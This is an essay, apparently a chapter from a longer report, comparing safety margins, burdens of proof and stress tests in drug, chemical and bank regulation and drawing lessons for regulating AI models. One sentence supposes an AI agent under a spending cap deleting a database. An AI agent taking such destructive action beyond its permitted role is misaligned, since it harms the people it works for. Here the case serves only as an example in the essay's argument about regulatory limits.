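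The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the first trials of a drug in people, bases the starting dose on both the drug's expected activity and safety factors. Healthy volunteers should start below the dose expected to be active, unless the company has a robust scientific reason to start higher. Companies must justify their safety factors by considering how new the drug is, how relevant the test animals are to humans, and the shape of the dose-response curve. Where that curve is steep, later dose increases should be smaller.

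The extra caution can leave people with advanced cancer almost untreated, because their first dose may be thousands of times too small. *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection* (Saber, 2023), a preliminary analysis from the American drug regulator, looked at 23 cancer drugs that activate the immune system. Patients in the trials later received doses between 1 and 20,000 times the first doses that the companies' models had proposed.

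The newer method can also produce dangerously high doses. Saber tried a simple formula on a group of drugs that bind to T cells. About 43% of the resulting doses were higher than doses patients had already received, equal to them, or less than three times lower, mostly because the formula used laboratory measurements even from tests that weren't relevant to the drug.

### What a margin needs

A safety margin works if someone has measured the test and the real use on the same scale, and if harm grows smoothly along that scale. If halving a dose roughly halves the harm, a regulator who picks a factor of 10 when 20 would have been right has made a moderate mistake. But if harm appears suddenly at some dose, the factor works only if it happens to keep people below that dose. *Immunocytokines in cancer* gives this as a reason not to rely on animal-based margins alone for drugs that strongly stimulate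 the immune system.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to allow for a safety margin. The most suitable quantities for applying one are probably limits on what an AI system may do. For example, a company can cap the money an AI agent may spend without approval, and the cap is in the same unit as the loss. A firm that could bear a loss of $10,000 might set the cap at $1,000. But the cap limits only harm done through payments, so it would not stop the agent from deleting a database.

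The number of users is also easy to measure. Harm from ordinary mistakes, such as bad medical advice, should grow roughly in proportion to it. For rare misuse, if one user in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack, the chance that at least one attacker has access is about 1% with 10,000 users and 63% with a million. A margin on the number of users would therefore help at first, provided attackers were no more likely than anyone else to be early users. But attackers may well be more eager to get access, so the developer would also have to check who the users are. A developer that releases open weights can't limit the number of users.

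Computing power is a poorer scale for safety margins, even though the AI Act uses it to help decide which models need closer attention. Developers can measure it precisely, but nobody knows how much less dangerous a model would be if trained with a tenth as much. Better training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, so a margin that was adequate one year could be too small the next.

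Scores on tests of dangerous abilities are closer to the harm itself, but they can't be treated like doses because danger can rise much faster than the score. If an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gives a novice a 50% chance at each, the whole attack works about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it works about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. A rise in the test score from 50% to 80% could therefore mean a hundredfold increase in the chance of a successful attack. Real steps differ in difficulty, and one that the model can't help with may block the whole attack until a later model solves it.

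A model test may also have the same flaw as an animal test on the wrong species. If a developer tests a model without the tools that users will later connect to it, the test could find no dangerous ability at any level of effort. A safety margin added to that result would mean as little as the margin added to the monkeys' 50-milligram dose.

A regulator who wanted a safety margin on a model's ability would do better to copy the newer method for drugs. The regulator could have researchers ask novices to attempt a safe simulation of a difficult step in an attack, some with the model and some without, and find the weakest help that noticeably raises their success rate. Developers would then have to keep the released model below that level. Like the first dose of a new drug, the limit would depend on an account of how the harm happens, so it would offer little protection against a route that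 nobody had thought to test.

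## Who must prove safety, and how strongly: chemicals and drugs

Safety factors reward companies for testing their products. A law can go further and forbid sales until the maker shows that a product is safe, or it can allow sales until a regulator shows that the product is dangerous. This choice determines who bears the burden of proof. The standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be, is a separate choice, but the two interact.

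Suppose the evidence gives a 20% probability that a solvent is harmful. The solvent stays on sale whether the regulator must show that it is more likely than not harmful or the company must show that it is more likely than not safe, so moving the burden of proof alone doesn't change the outcome. With the burden on the company, the solvent comes off the market only if the required probability of safety is above 80%.

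Ambiguity makes the burden of proof matter much more. If the evidence shows only that the probability of harm is between 10% and 60%, nobody can show that the solvent is more likely than not to be harmful, or more likely than not to be safe. Whoever carries the burden therefore loses, even under this modest standard.

### A law that required proof of harm

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, or TSCA, put the burden of proof on the Environmental Protection Agency. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market, and the EPA could restrict one only by showing that it posed an "unreasonable risk". Before the EPA could require a manufacturer to test a chemical, it had to show that the chemical might be risky or that exposure was substantial, which was hard to do without tests. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but did not have to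 test it. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could start.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted five. Only about 15% of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. Companies had little reason to run tests, since a bad result would have given the EPA the evidence it lacked.

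The EPA spent ten years on a rule for asbestos, one of the five, and its experts reviewed more than a hundred studies. In 1989 it ordered a phase-out of almost all asbestos products, which it expected to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The EPA lost because of how much it had to prove, although the formal standard of proof was not especially high. It needed "substantial evidence", which the court defined as what a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, and which can be less than the weight of the evidence. The judges also accepted that asbestos dust causes lung cancer. However, TSCA required the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The EPA therefore had to show that warning labels, workplace limits and every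 other milder measure would fail, but it had compared a ban only with taking no further action.

The Fifth Circuit also faulted the EPA's cost-benefit analysis. Banning asbestos pipe would have cost $128 million to $227 million to save about three lives, and the EPA had refused to consider the harm from substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. These objections were reasonable, like the European court's objection to the fipronil restrictions. But a regulator that must work out the costs and benefits of every milder option before banning anything will seldom finish. According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law.

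American asbestos consumption fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred by the 2020s. Lawsuits helped. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, credits a 1973 ruling in favor of an insulation worker with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. Lawsuits are a weaker substitute for regulation when victims can't tell which chemical made them ill.

### A finding either way

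Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016. It dropped the "least burdensome" requirement, told the EPA to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable, and made it easier for the agency to order tests. Companies can also no longer start producing a new chemical just because the EPA has not objected. The agency must first make a finding on the chemical. If it finds that the chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk, the company may go ahead. If it finds that the chemical may present such a risk, or that the agency has too little information to judge, it must issue an order restricting the chemical.

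*TSCA Mid-Year Update*, by the lawyers Duvall, Carra and colleagues (2026), reports that the EPA routinely misses its 90-day deadline and had 571 submissions waiting in June 2026. In the first half of the year, the EPA made only 13 "not likely" findings. Every other review it completed found that the chemical or new use may present an unreasonable risk. The resulting order usually lets the company make the chemical under conditions, so any false alarms mostly lead to delays and restrictions, not bans. The figures do not show how many of the restrictions were necessary.

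The EPA still carries the burden of proof for chemicals already on the market, and it acts slowly. It finished its evaluation of the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and then had two years to issue a final rule, but it still had not issued one by June 2026. It also had not used its power to order tests since October 2024.

The courts have also held the EPA to a strict standard. Its 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, banned 40 of 53 uses. The Fifth Circuit struck the rule down in September 2026. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) explains that the EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, whereas the court wanted a finding for each use. The EPA had also assumed, without enough evidence, that workers wore no protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) notes that "substantial evidence" under TSCA is a stricter standard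 than American agencies ordinarily face.

Four months earlier, the EPA had lost a case in another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, for regulating too little. Duvall and colleagues report that the court sent back a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. TSCA requires restrictions on certain toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things, so the EPA had to justify inaction. It lost both cases for lack of substantial evidence because the law had set opposite defaults.

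In 2024, the EPA issued a narrower asbestos ban. The Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to it in November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, because no challenger had shown a right to sue. The ban therefore survived without the judges examining the evidence for it.

Congress may change the rules for new chemicals again. Borst (2026) reports in *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* that a House draft from January 2026 would make it harder for the EPA to take extra time. A Senate draft followed in February, but nobody had formally introduced either by late June.

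### No data, no market

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and applies the principle "no data, no market" to both old and new chemicals. Anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data to sell it, and larger quantities require more data. By the last main deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances. The US Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) led to required tests on fewer than 200 substances in roughly its first 25 years.

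The comparison makes REACH look somewhat better than it is, because companies may submit old studies or infer a chemical's effects from those of similar chemicals, and many registrations had gaps. The EU responded by raising the minimum share of registrations that its chemicals agency must check from 5% to 20%. Companies that must prove safety have an incentive to submit data that looks complete, so someone has to check it.

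REACH also shifts only part of the burden of proof to companies. They must supply the data, but authorities who want to restrict a registered substance must usually still show that its risk is unacceptable. For some of the most hazardous substances, companies bear more of the burden and must apply for permission to keep using them. The Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025 but missed that date.

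### Two disasters and two drug laws

Drug laws go further than REACH by also requiring a company to persuade the regulator before it can sell a drug. People who propose an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, have this system in mind.

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and sold the syrup without testing its toxicity. The syrup killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required safety tests, and the FDA could seize the syrup only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set time, initially 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

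Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide in the late 1950s and early 1960s. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company for more data. In 1962 Congress ended the rule that let a new drug go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time, and it made a similar change for new chemicals in 2016. The 1962 law also required companies to show that their drugs work, with "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations".

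The second requirement came from Senate hearings about expensive and useless medicines. It had little to do with thalidomide, which did work as a sedative. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

TSCA and the drug law both use the phrase "substantial evidence", but under TSCA the regulator needs it to restrict a product, and under the drug law the company needs it to sell one.

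| Law | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| TSCA, existing chemicals | The EPA must show unreasonable risk | The chemical stays on sale |
| TSCA, new chemicals since 2016 | The EPA must make a finding either way | The company faces an order with restrictions |
| REACH | The company must supply data, and authorities must usually show unacceptable risk | A registered chemical stays on sale |
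| US drugs, 1938 to 1962 | The company had to submit evidence of safety, and the FDA had to object in time | The FDA could object, but its silence let the drug through |
| US drugs since 1962 | The company must show that the drug is safe and works | The drug stays off the market |

### How a drug reaches patients

An American drug company goes through these steps:

1. It tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then notifies the FDA that it wants to test it on people. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trials can begin.
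2. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find tolerable doses. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works.
3. In phase 3, hundreds or thousands of patients receive either the drug or a comparison treatment, usually at random. The trials meant to prove that the drug works are known as pivotal trials.
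4. The company submits its results. The FDA weighs the drug's benefits against its risks and decides whether to approve it, typically within a year.
5. After approval, the company must report side effects, and the FDA can require new warnings or further studies.
6. If the drug turns out to be too dangerous or not to work, the FDA can withdraw its approval, but it normally has to offer the company a hearing first. Companies often pull the drug themselves before that.

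The burden of proof therefore changes as a drug moves from testing to sale. At the start, a small trial can go ahead if the FDA does not respond. Later, the drug cannot be sold until the FDA approves it. After approval, it stays on sale unless somebody acts to remove it.

### The 2.5% convention

A useless drug can look effective if the patients who take it happen to do well. Researchers conventionally set the bar for a pivotal trial so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. They then recruit enough patients that an effective drug has an 80% or 90% chance of passing. Raising the bar without adding patients would stop more useless drugs but also more effective ones.

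The share of approved drugs that are useless depends on how many of the drugs companies test work, as well as on the 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes a trial. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs in one trial each, and a working drug has a 90% chance of passing. If half of the drugs work, 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones pass, so under 3% of those that pass are useless. If only one in ten works, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones pass, so 20% of those that pass are useless.

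For decades the FDA generally wanted two successful trials. That cuts a useless drug's chance of passing to 2.5% of 2.5%, or about 6 in 10,000, but it also gives a good drug two chances to fail. If half of the 1,000 drugs work, requiring a second trial keeps out about 12 useless drugs and loses 45 good ones. If only one in ten works, it keeps out about 22 useless drugs and loses 9 good ones.

In February 2026 the FDA changed its default from two pivotal trials to one plus "confirmatory evidence", which can come from laboratory science, animal studies or related drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that two trials made sense when companies tested inert substances, but that companies now understand how their drugs act. They estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for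 two trials if, for example, a drug's mechanism is unclear or a trial has a weakness.

This change is smaller than it sounds. Congress has allowed approval based on one trial since 1997, as Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out, and most cancer drugs were already approved that way. Former FDA officials were uneasy about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

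Whether the change is wise depends largely on what share of the drugs in pivotal trials work, and Prasad and Makary don't estimate that share. They are right that a second trial adds little if both trials have the same flaw, such as an outdated comparison treatment. But knowledge of a drug's mechanism can mislead too. TeGenero knew which molecule its antibody would bind to and still misjudged the antibody's effects in people.

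### A different threshold for each disease

The 2.5% threshold takes no account of how bad the disease is. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least harm for each of the diseases that cause the most early deaths in the United States. An earlier version, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method. Leaving aside the harm done during the trial itself, the expected harm per patient is

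½ × *c*₁ × (chance of approving a useless drug) + ½ × *c*₂ × (chance of rejecting a good drug)

Here *c*₁ is the harm to a patient from the side effects of a useless drug, and *c*₂ is the harm to a patient who goes without a good one. Both run from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). The halves reflect the assumption that a drug entering the trial is as likely to work as not. Montazerhodjat and Lo set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every disease, using national statistics on harm from medical treatment, and based *c*₂ on each disease's deaths and disability. They also counted the harm to trial patients who receive a useless drug and to everyone else who waits while a larger trial recruits. They then chose the threshold and the trial size together.

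The values of *c*₁ and *c*₂ also determine a break-even probability, like those in the release example. Once the trial is over, approving the drug does less expected harm than rejecting it if the probability that it works is above *c*₁ ÷ (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best chance of passing a useless drug | Approve if the drug's chance of working is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 9% |
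| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 13% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 13% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 58% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 58% |

The conventional 2.5% threshold is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. The published version by Isakov and colleagues gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

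The direction of this result is persuasive, but the numbers are sensitive to the model's assumptions. The model counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. Yet it assumes a good drug has only a small effect, an eighth of a standard deviation on whatever the trial measures. If a drug for pancreatic cancer relieved a tenth of the disease's burden, *c*₂ would be 0.071, and the FDA should approve the drug only if its chance of working was above about 50%, not 9%.

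The model also holds the quality of the drugs fixed. If useless drugs had a 28% chance of passing, companies would have more reason to test drugs that were unlikely to work. If only one in ten tested drugs worked, more than 70% of those that passed would be useless.

The FDA has not adopted thresholds for individual diseases. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The first design approach it proposes is to calibrate the trial to a conventional error rate (*FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, 2026).

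A regulator of AI models could use the same formula, with one value for the harm of releasing a dangerous model and another for the harm of holding back a safe one. Isakov and colleagues could estimate these harms from health statistics and assume even odds for a drug that had already passed earlier trials, but nobody has comparable figures for a catastrophe that has never happened. Using the formula would still require the regulator to state how much worse one mistake is than the other.

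### What delay costs

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known early estimate of what the 1962 law cost patients. He found that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. After allowing for the useless drugs that the law kept out, he estimated that consumers lost as much as they would from a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

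Not all of the decline was due to the law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not introduce a similar requirement at the time. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If US research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly halved it. This may overstate the law's effect, because the two countries also differed in other ways.

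In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and commit to deadlines. The reform shortened the wait for a decision on evidence that companies had already gathered, without lowering the standard of proof. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years, even if faster review caused all of it.

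Review deadlines may also have made drug approvals less safe. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data.

Critics also argue that the FDA has an incentive to be too slow. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) points out that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while people who die waiting for a good one are in an "invisible graveyard". This is a good reason to expect officials to lean towards delaying or rejecting good drugs, but it doesn't establish how strongly. Companies and patients' groups also press officials to approve drugs.

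### Vioxx and the harms that trials miss

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. It relieved pain about as well as older drugs and caused fewer stomach ulcers. In 2000 a trial found several times as many heart attacks among patients on Vioxx as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, when Merck withdrew it after another trial found that it about doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

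FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the risks found in trials to national sales, but even the lower figure would make this one of the worst drug disasters on record.

The evidence from the 2000 trial was ambiguous, so it mattered who had the burden of proof. Before approval, Merck would have had to explain the heart attacks to get the drug onto the market, but the FDA had already approved it, so it stayed on the market despite the uncertainty.

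Trials before approval are also too small to rule out rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. If 20 million people then take the drug, 20,000 of them could be harmed. Likewise, an AI model that passes 3,000 test runs could still fail about once in 1,000 uses, even if the tests closely resemble real use.

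### Approval before the proof is complete

In 1992, after years of pressure from AIDS patients, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company may sell a drug based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. It still bears the burden of proof, but the initial standard is lower.

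Some of these drugs worked very well. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the drop is visible in national statistics.

The overall record of accelerated approval is mixed. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years after approval, only 20 had been shown in confirmatory trials to help patients live longer or feel better. The FDA had still converted 29 to full approval, sometimes because a later trial had again shown an improvement in an indirect measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and the other seven remained unresolved.

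Companies have little reason to hurry with a trial that could end their sales. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of these had missed their original completion dates.

Withdrawing a drug can be slow even after a trial fails. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the FDA's decision to withdraw the drug, which kept its approval until 2023.

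Congress responded in late 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval, and by making such approvals easier to withdraw. The economist Charles Manski would go further and limit how many patients can get a drug while the trials continue. An AI regulator could similarly refuse a provisional release until studies to confirm the model's safety had started, and let the permission lapse if the developer missed the deadline for results. This approach would work only for hosted models.

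## Testing against severe scenarios: bank supervision

A regulator can assume that a disaster happens and work out which firms would survive, without having to argue about how likely it is. Bank supervisors do this with stress tests. They write a scenario, such as a deep recession, estimate how much each bank would lose, and require the bank to hold enough capital to absorb the loss.

### From a scenario to a capital requirement

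The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stress-tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The largest take the test every year and the others generally every second year. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes the procedure.

The Fed writes the scenario itself, setting out paths for 28 variables, including unemployment, share prices and interest rates. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Banks with large trading businesses must also assume a sudden market shock and the bankruptcy of the trading partner whose collapse would cost them most.

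The banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans and securities. If the data on some group of loans are too poor to use, the Fed assigns those loans a high loss rate, such as one higher than it projects for 90% of other banks. This rewards better data, as the safety factors for chemicals do.

The Fed then runs the scenario and the data through 21 models of its own. For most loans, it calculates

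loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost in a default × balance at default

The probability here is the chance that a borrower defaults if the recession happens. The Fed can estimate it from past recessions, and nobody has to estimate the chance of the recession.

Take an invented bank with $26 billion of capital and $200 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. Its capital ratio is 13%. The Fed projects these losses over the nine quarters of the test:

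| Type of asset | Balance | Probability of default | Share lost in a default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home mortgages | $100 billion | 6% | 40% | $2.4 billion |
| Commercial property loans | $40 billion | 20% | 45% | $3.6 billion |
| Credit cards | $20 billion | 20% | 90% | $3.6 billion |
| Trading and other assets | | | | $2.4 billion |
| Total | | | | $12 billion |

Before these losses, the bank would earn $5 billion over the same period. Ignoring taxes, its capital falls by $7 billion, to $19 billion, or 9.5% of risk-weighted assets. The Fed assumes that the bank keeps lending as much as before. Otherwise a bank could protect its projected ratio by planning to turn borrowers away during a recession.

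The pass level is a capital ratio of 4.5%. Before 2020, the Fed could stop a bank from paying dividends if the bank would have fallen below the minimum in the scenario. Since then, it has used the result to set a "stress capital buffer" for each bank:

buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + a year's planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets

If the bank plans to pay $1 billion in dividends, its buffer is 13% − 9.5% + 0.5% = 4%. The buffer is never less than 2.5%. The bank must therefore hold 4.5% + 4% = 8.5%, or $17 billion. A bank that started with exactly that much, went through the scenario and paid its dividends would end up at the 4.5% minimum. If its capital drops below 8.5%, it faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. The biggest banks must hold a further surcharge.

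### Severe, plausible and without a probability

A regulator who wanted the expected loss would multiply the $7 billion by the chance of such a recession. If that chance could be anything from 1% to 10%, the expected loss would range from $70 million to $700 million. The stress test requires capital for the full $7 billion whatever the chance is. This is a form of ambiguity aversion, and it resembles maximin because only the outcome in the bad scenario counts. Maximin without limits would require capital against the loss of every asset the bank owns, so supervisors consider only scenarios that are severe but plausible.

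The Federal Reserve uses history to decide what is plausible. In the scenario in its 2025 proposal, share prices fall by 50% plus half of their percentage change over the previous year, with this adjustment limited to 10 percentage points either way. Shares that rose by 12% in the previous year would fall by 56%, and shares that rose by 30% would fall by 60%. The Fed chose 50% because share prices fell by 46% in the recessions of 1973 and 2001 and by 48% in the crisis of 2007 to 2009. It decided against a range reaching 65% because American shares have not fallen that far since the Second World War.

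Making the scenario harsher after a boom is a sensible correction. Banks' recent losses are usually lowest near the end of a boom, so a requirement based on those losses would be loosest just before a crash.

This method still relies partly on probability. By ruling out a 65% fall, the Fed has in effect judged it too unlikely to be worth guarding against. Sunstein says the same of anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic. But it is much easier to agree that a crash like that of 2008 could happen again than to agree on whether its chance is 1% or 10%.

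Actual conditions can also be worse than the scenario. American unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, compared with a peak of 10% in that year's scenario. The big banks survived, but the government was spending trillions of dollars to support households and businesses, so their survival does not show that 10% was severe enough.

### The test of 2009

Early in 2009, investors did not know which large American banks were solvent. The Fed and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets. They projected that these banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the more adverse of two scenarios. They found that ten of the banks needed more capital, $185 billion in total. Steps the banks had already taken reduced that to $75 billion, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

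The banks had six months to raise the money, and the US Treasury promised to supply whatever private investors would not. Only GMAC, a car lender, needed more from the government.

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino (2014) used share prices to check whether investors learned anything new from the test. Investors had largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps than expected lost value when the regulators published the results. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time, later described the test as a turning point in the crisis.

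That may be right, but the effect of the test is hard to separate from other events at the time. Share prices had started to recover two months before the results. The Treasury's promise may have reassured investors as much as the figures did, and bad results without such a promise could have started a panic.

The scenario also turned out to be less extreme than it looked. Its unemployment rate averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. The actual averages were 9.3% and 9.6%, so the "more adverse" scenario was too mild for the first year.

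Since 2009, the tested banks have more than doubled their capital ratios and added over $1 trillion in capital. The Federal Reserve credits this to stress tests and stronger capital rules, so the share due to the tests is unclear. Kristle Cortés and colleagues (2020) found that the banks most affected by the tests charged small businesses more for loans and lent less in riskier places. Total lending to small businesses did not noticeably fall, because other banks replaced the missing loans.

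### Institutions that passed and then failed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American mortgages. A 1992 law required their regulator to test whether they could survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses combined with a large move in interest rates, and the test took effect in 2002. Both companies passed in early 2008. The government took them over that September and eventually put nearly $190 billion into them.

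*The failure of supervisory stress testing* (2015), by the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, attributes the failure to two mistakes. The regulator never updated its model of mortgage losses, even though lenders had changed the kinds of mortgages they made. It also used a scenario in which house prices did not fall nearly enough. Either mistake would have made the projected losses too low.

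European regulators made a different mistake in their 2010 and 2011 tests. Investors were mainly worried that governments such as Greece's would default, but the regulators counted losses on government bonds only if a bank held the bonds for trading, and banks held most of them as long-term investments. In July 2010, seven of the 91 banks tested failed, with a combined capital gap of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

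In July 2011, eight of 90 banks failed the European Union's stress test, with a combined capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed comfortably but needed a rescue in October because other institutions would no longer lend to it. The regulators had tested whether banks had enough capital but not whether they could keep borrowing.

That December, the European Banking Authority repeated the exercise with government bonds at market prices and a pass level of 9% instead of 5%. The gap was now €115 billion. The regulators had probably been reluctant to publish a scenario in which an EU government defaulted. They also had nothing like the US Treasury's promise, so a large gap would have been a problem that nobody had agreed to pay for. The 2011 test was still useful in one respect, because the regulators published each bank's holdings of government bonds, which let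 investors calculate the effects of a default for themselves.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in March 2023. It had grown so fast that its first Fed stress test was not due until 2024, but an earlier test would probably not have exposed its main weakness, which was its exposure to rising interest rates. The Fed bases its scenarios on post-war recessions, in which interest rates have typically fallen. Its 2022 scenario kept short-term rates near zero, while the Fed actually raised them from near zero to more than 4.5% within a year to fight inflation.

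Silicon Valley Bank had bought many long-term bonds, which lose market value when interest rates rise. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost $15 billion in value, almost as much as the bank's capital of about $16 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. But depositors became alarmed, withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw far more the next.

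A recession scenario with falling rates would have made the bank's bonds look like a strength, and a deeper recession would not have exposed the bank's weakness. A scenario can therefore be severe for most banks but favourable for one with an unusual business.

### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, a bank starts from its own failure and works out what would cause it. British regulators have required banks to run such tests since 2010.

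Silicon Valley Bank could have done a simple version of this test with a few lines of arithmetic. It held $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep to maturity. A rise of one percentage point in long-term rates would have reduced their value by about 6%, or $5.5 billion, so a rise of about three points would have wiped out the bank's $16 billion of capital. Its managers would then have had to judge whether such a rise was plausible. Long-term rates had risen by more than that in the late 1970s, and in 2022 they rose by about 2.4 points.

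This resembles the break-even analysis in the release example, but the breaking point is a set of facts rather than a probability. It helps most when the people writing an ordinary scenario share a mistaken belief, such as that interest rates always fall in a crisis.

A large bank can fail through thousands of combinations of events, and a reverse stress test will find only those that the analysts' models can represent. A bank that tests itself also has a reason to report far-fetched causes, such as all its borrowers defaulting at once, because nobody will ask it to prepare for them. Partly for these reasons, supervisors use reverse tests to start a discussion and seldom to set a capital requirement.

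In 2024, after Silicon Valley Bank's collapse, the Fed ran extra scenarios with rising interest rates and pressure on banks' deposits. It published the overall results but did not change any bank's capital requirement. The Fed could therefore explore unfamiliar dangers without having to defend each scenario as a basis for regulation, but banks had less reason to act on the results.

### Whether banks should see the test in advance

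For years the Fed announced the scenario early in the year but kept most details of its models secret. Banks complained that they could not predict or challenge a calculation that determined how many billions of dollars of capital they needed.

They had a point, because hidden models can contain mistakes. In 2024 Goldman Sachs persuaded the Fed that it had treated some of the bank's past expenses wrongly, and the Fed reduced the bank's buffer from 6.4% to 6.2%. Outsiders might find more such errors if they could read the equations. The Fed also argues that banks may lend more if they can predict their requirements, and that investors can make better use of the results if they know how the Fed produced them.

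The argument for keeping the models secret is that banks would exploit any errors in them. Suppose the Fed projects losses of 9% on the invented bank's commercial property loans and 3% on a newer kind of loan, but the bank privately expects both to lose 9%. If the bank moves $20 billion from the old kind to the new, its projected loss falls by $1.2 billion and its capital requirement by 0.6 percentage points. It can then pay $1.2 billion to its shareholders even though it is no safer than before. If other banks do the same, the whole system will hold too much of the asset that the Fed understands least.

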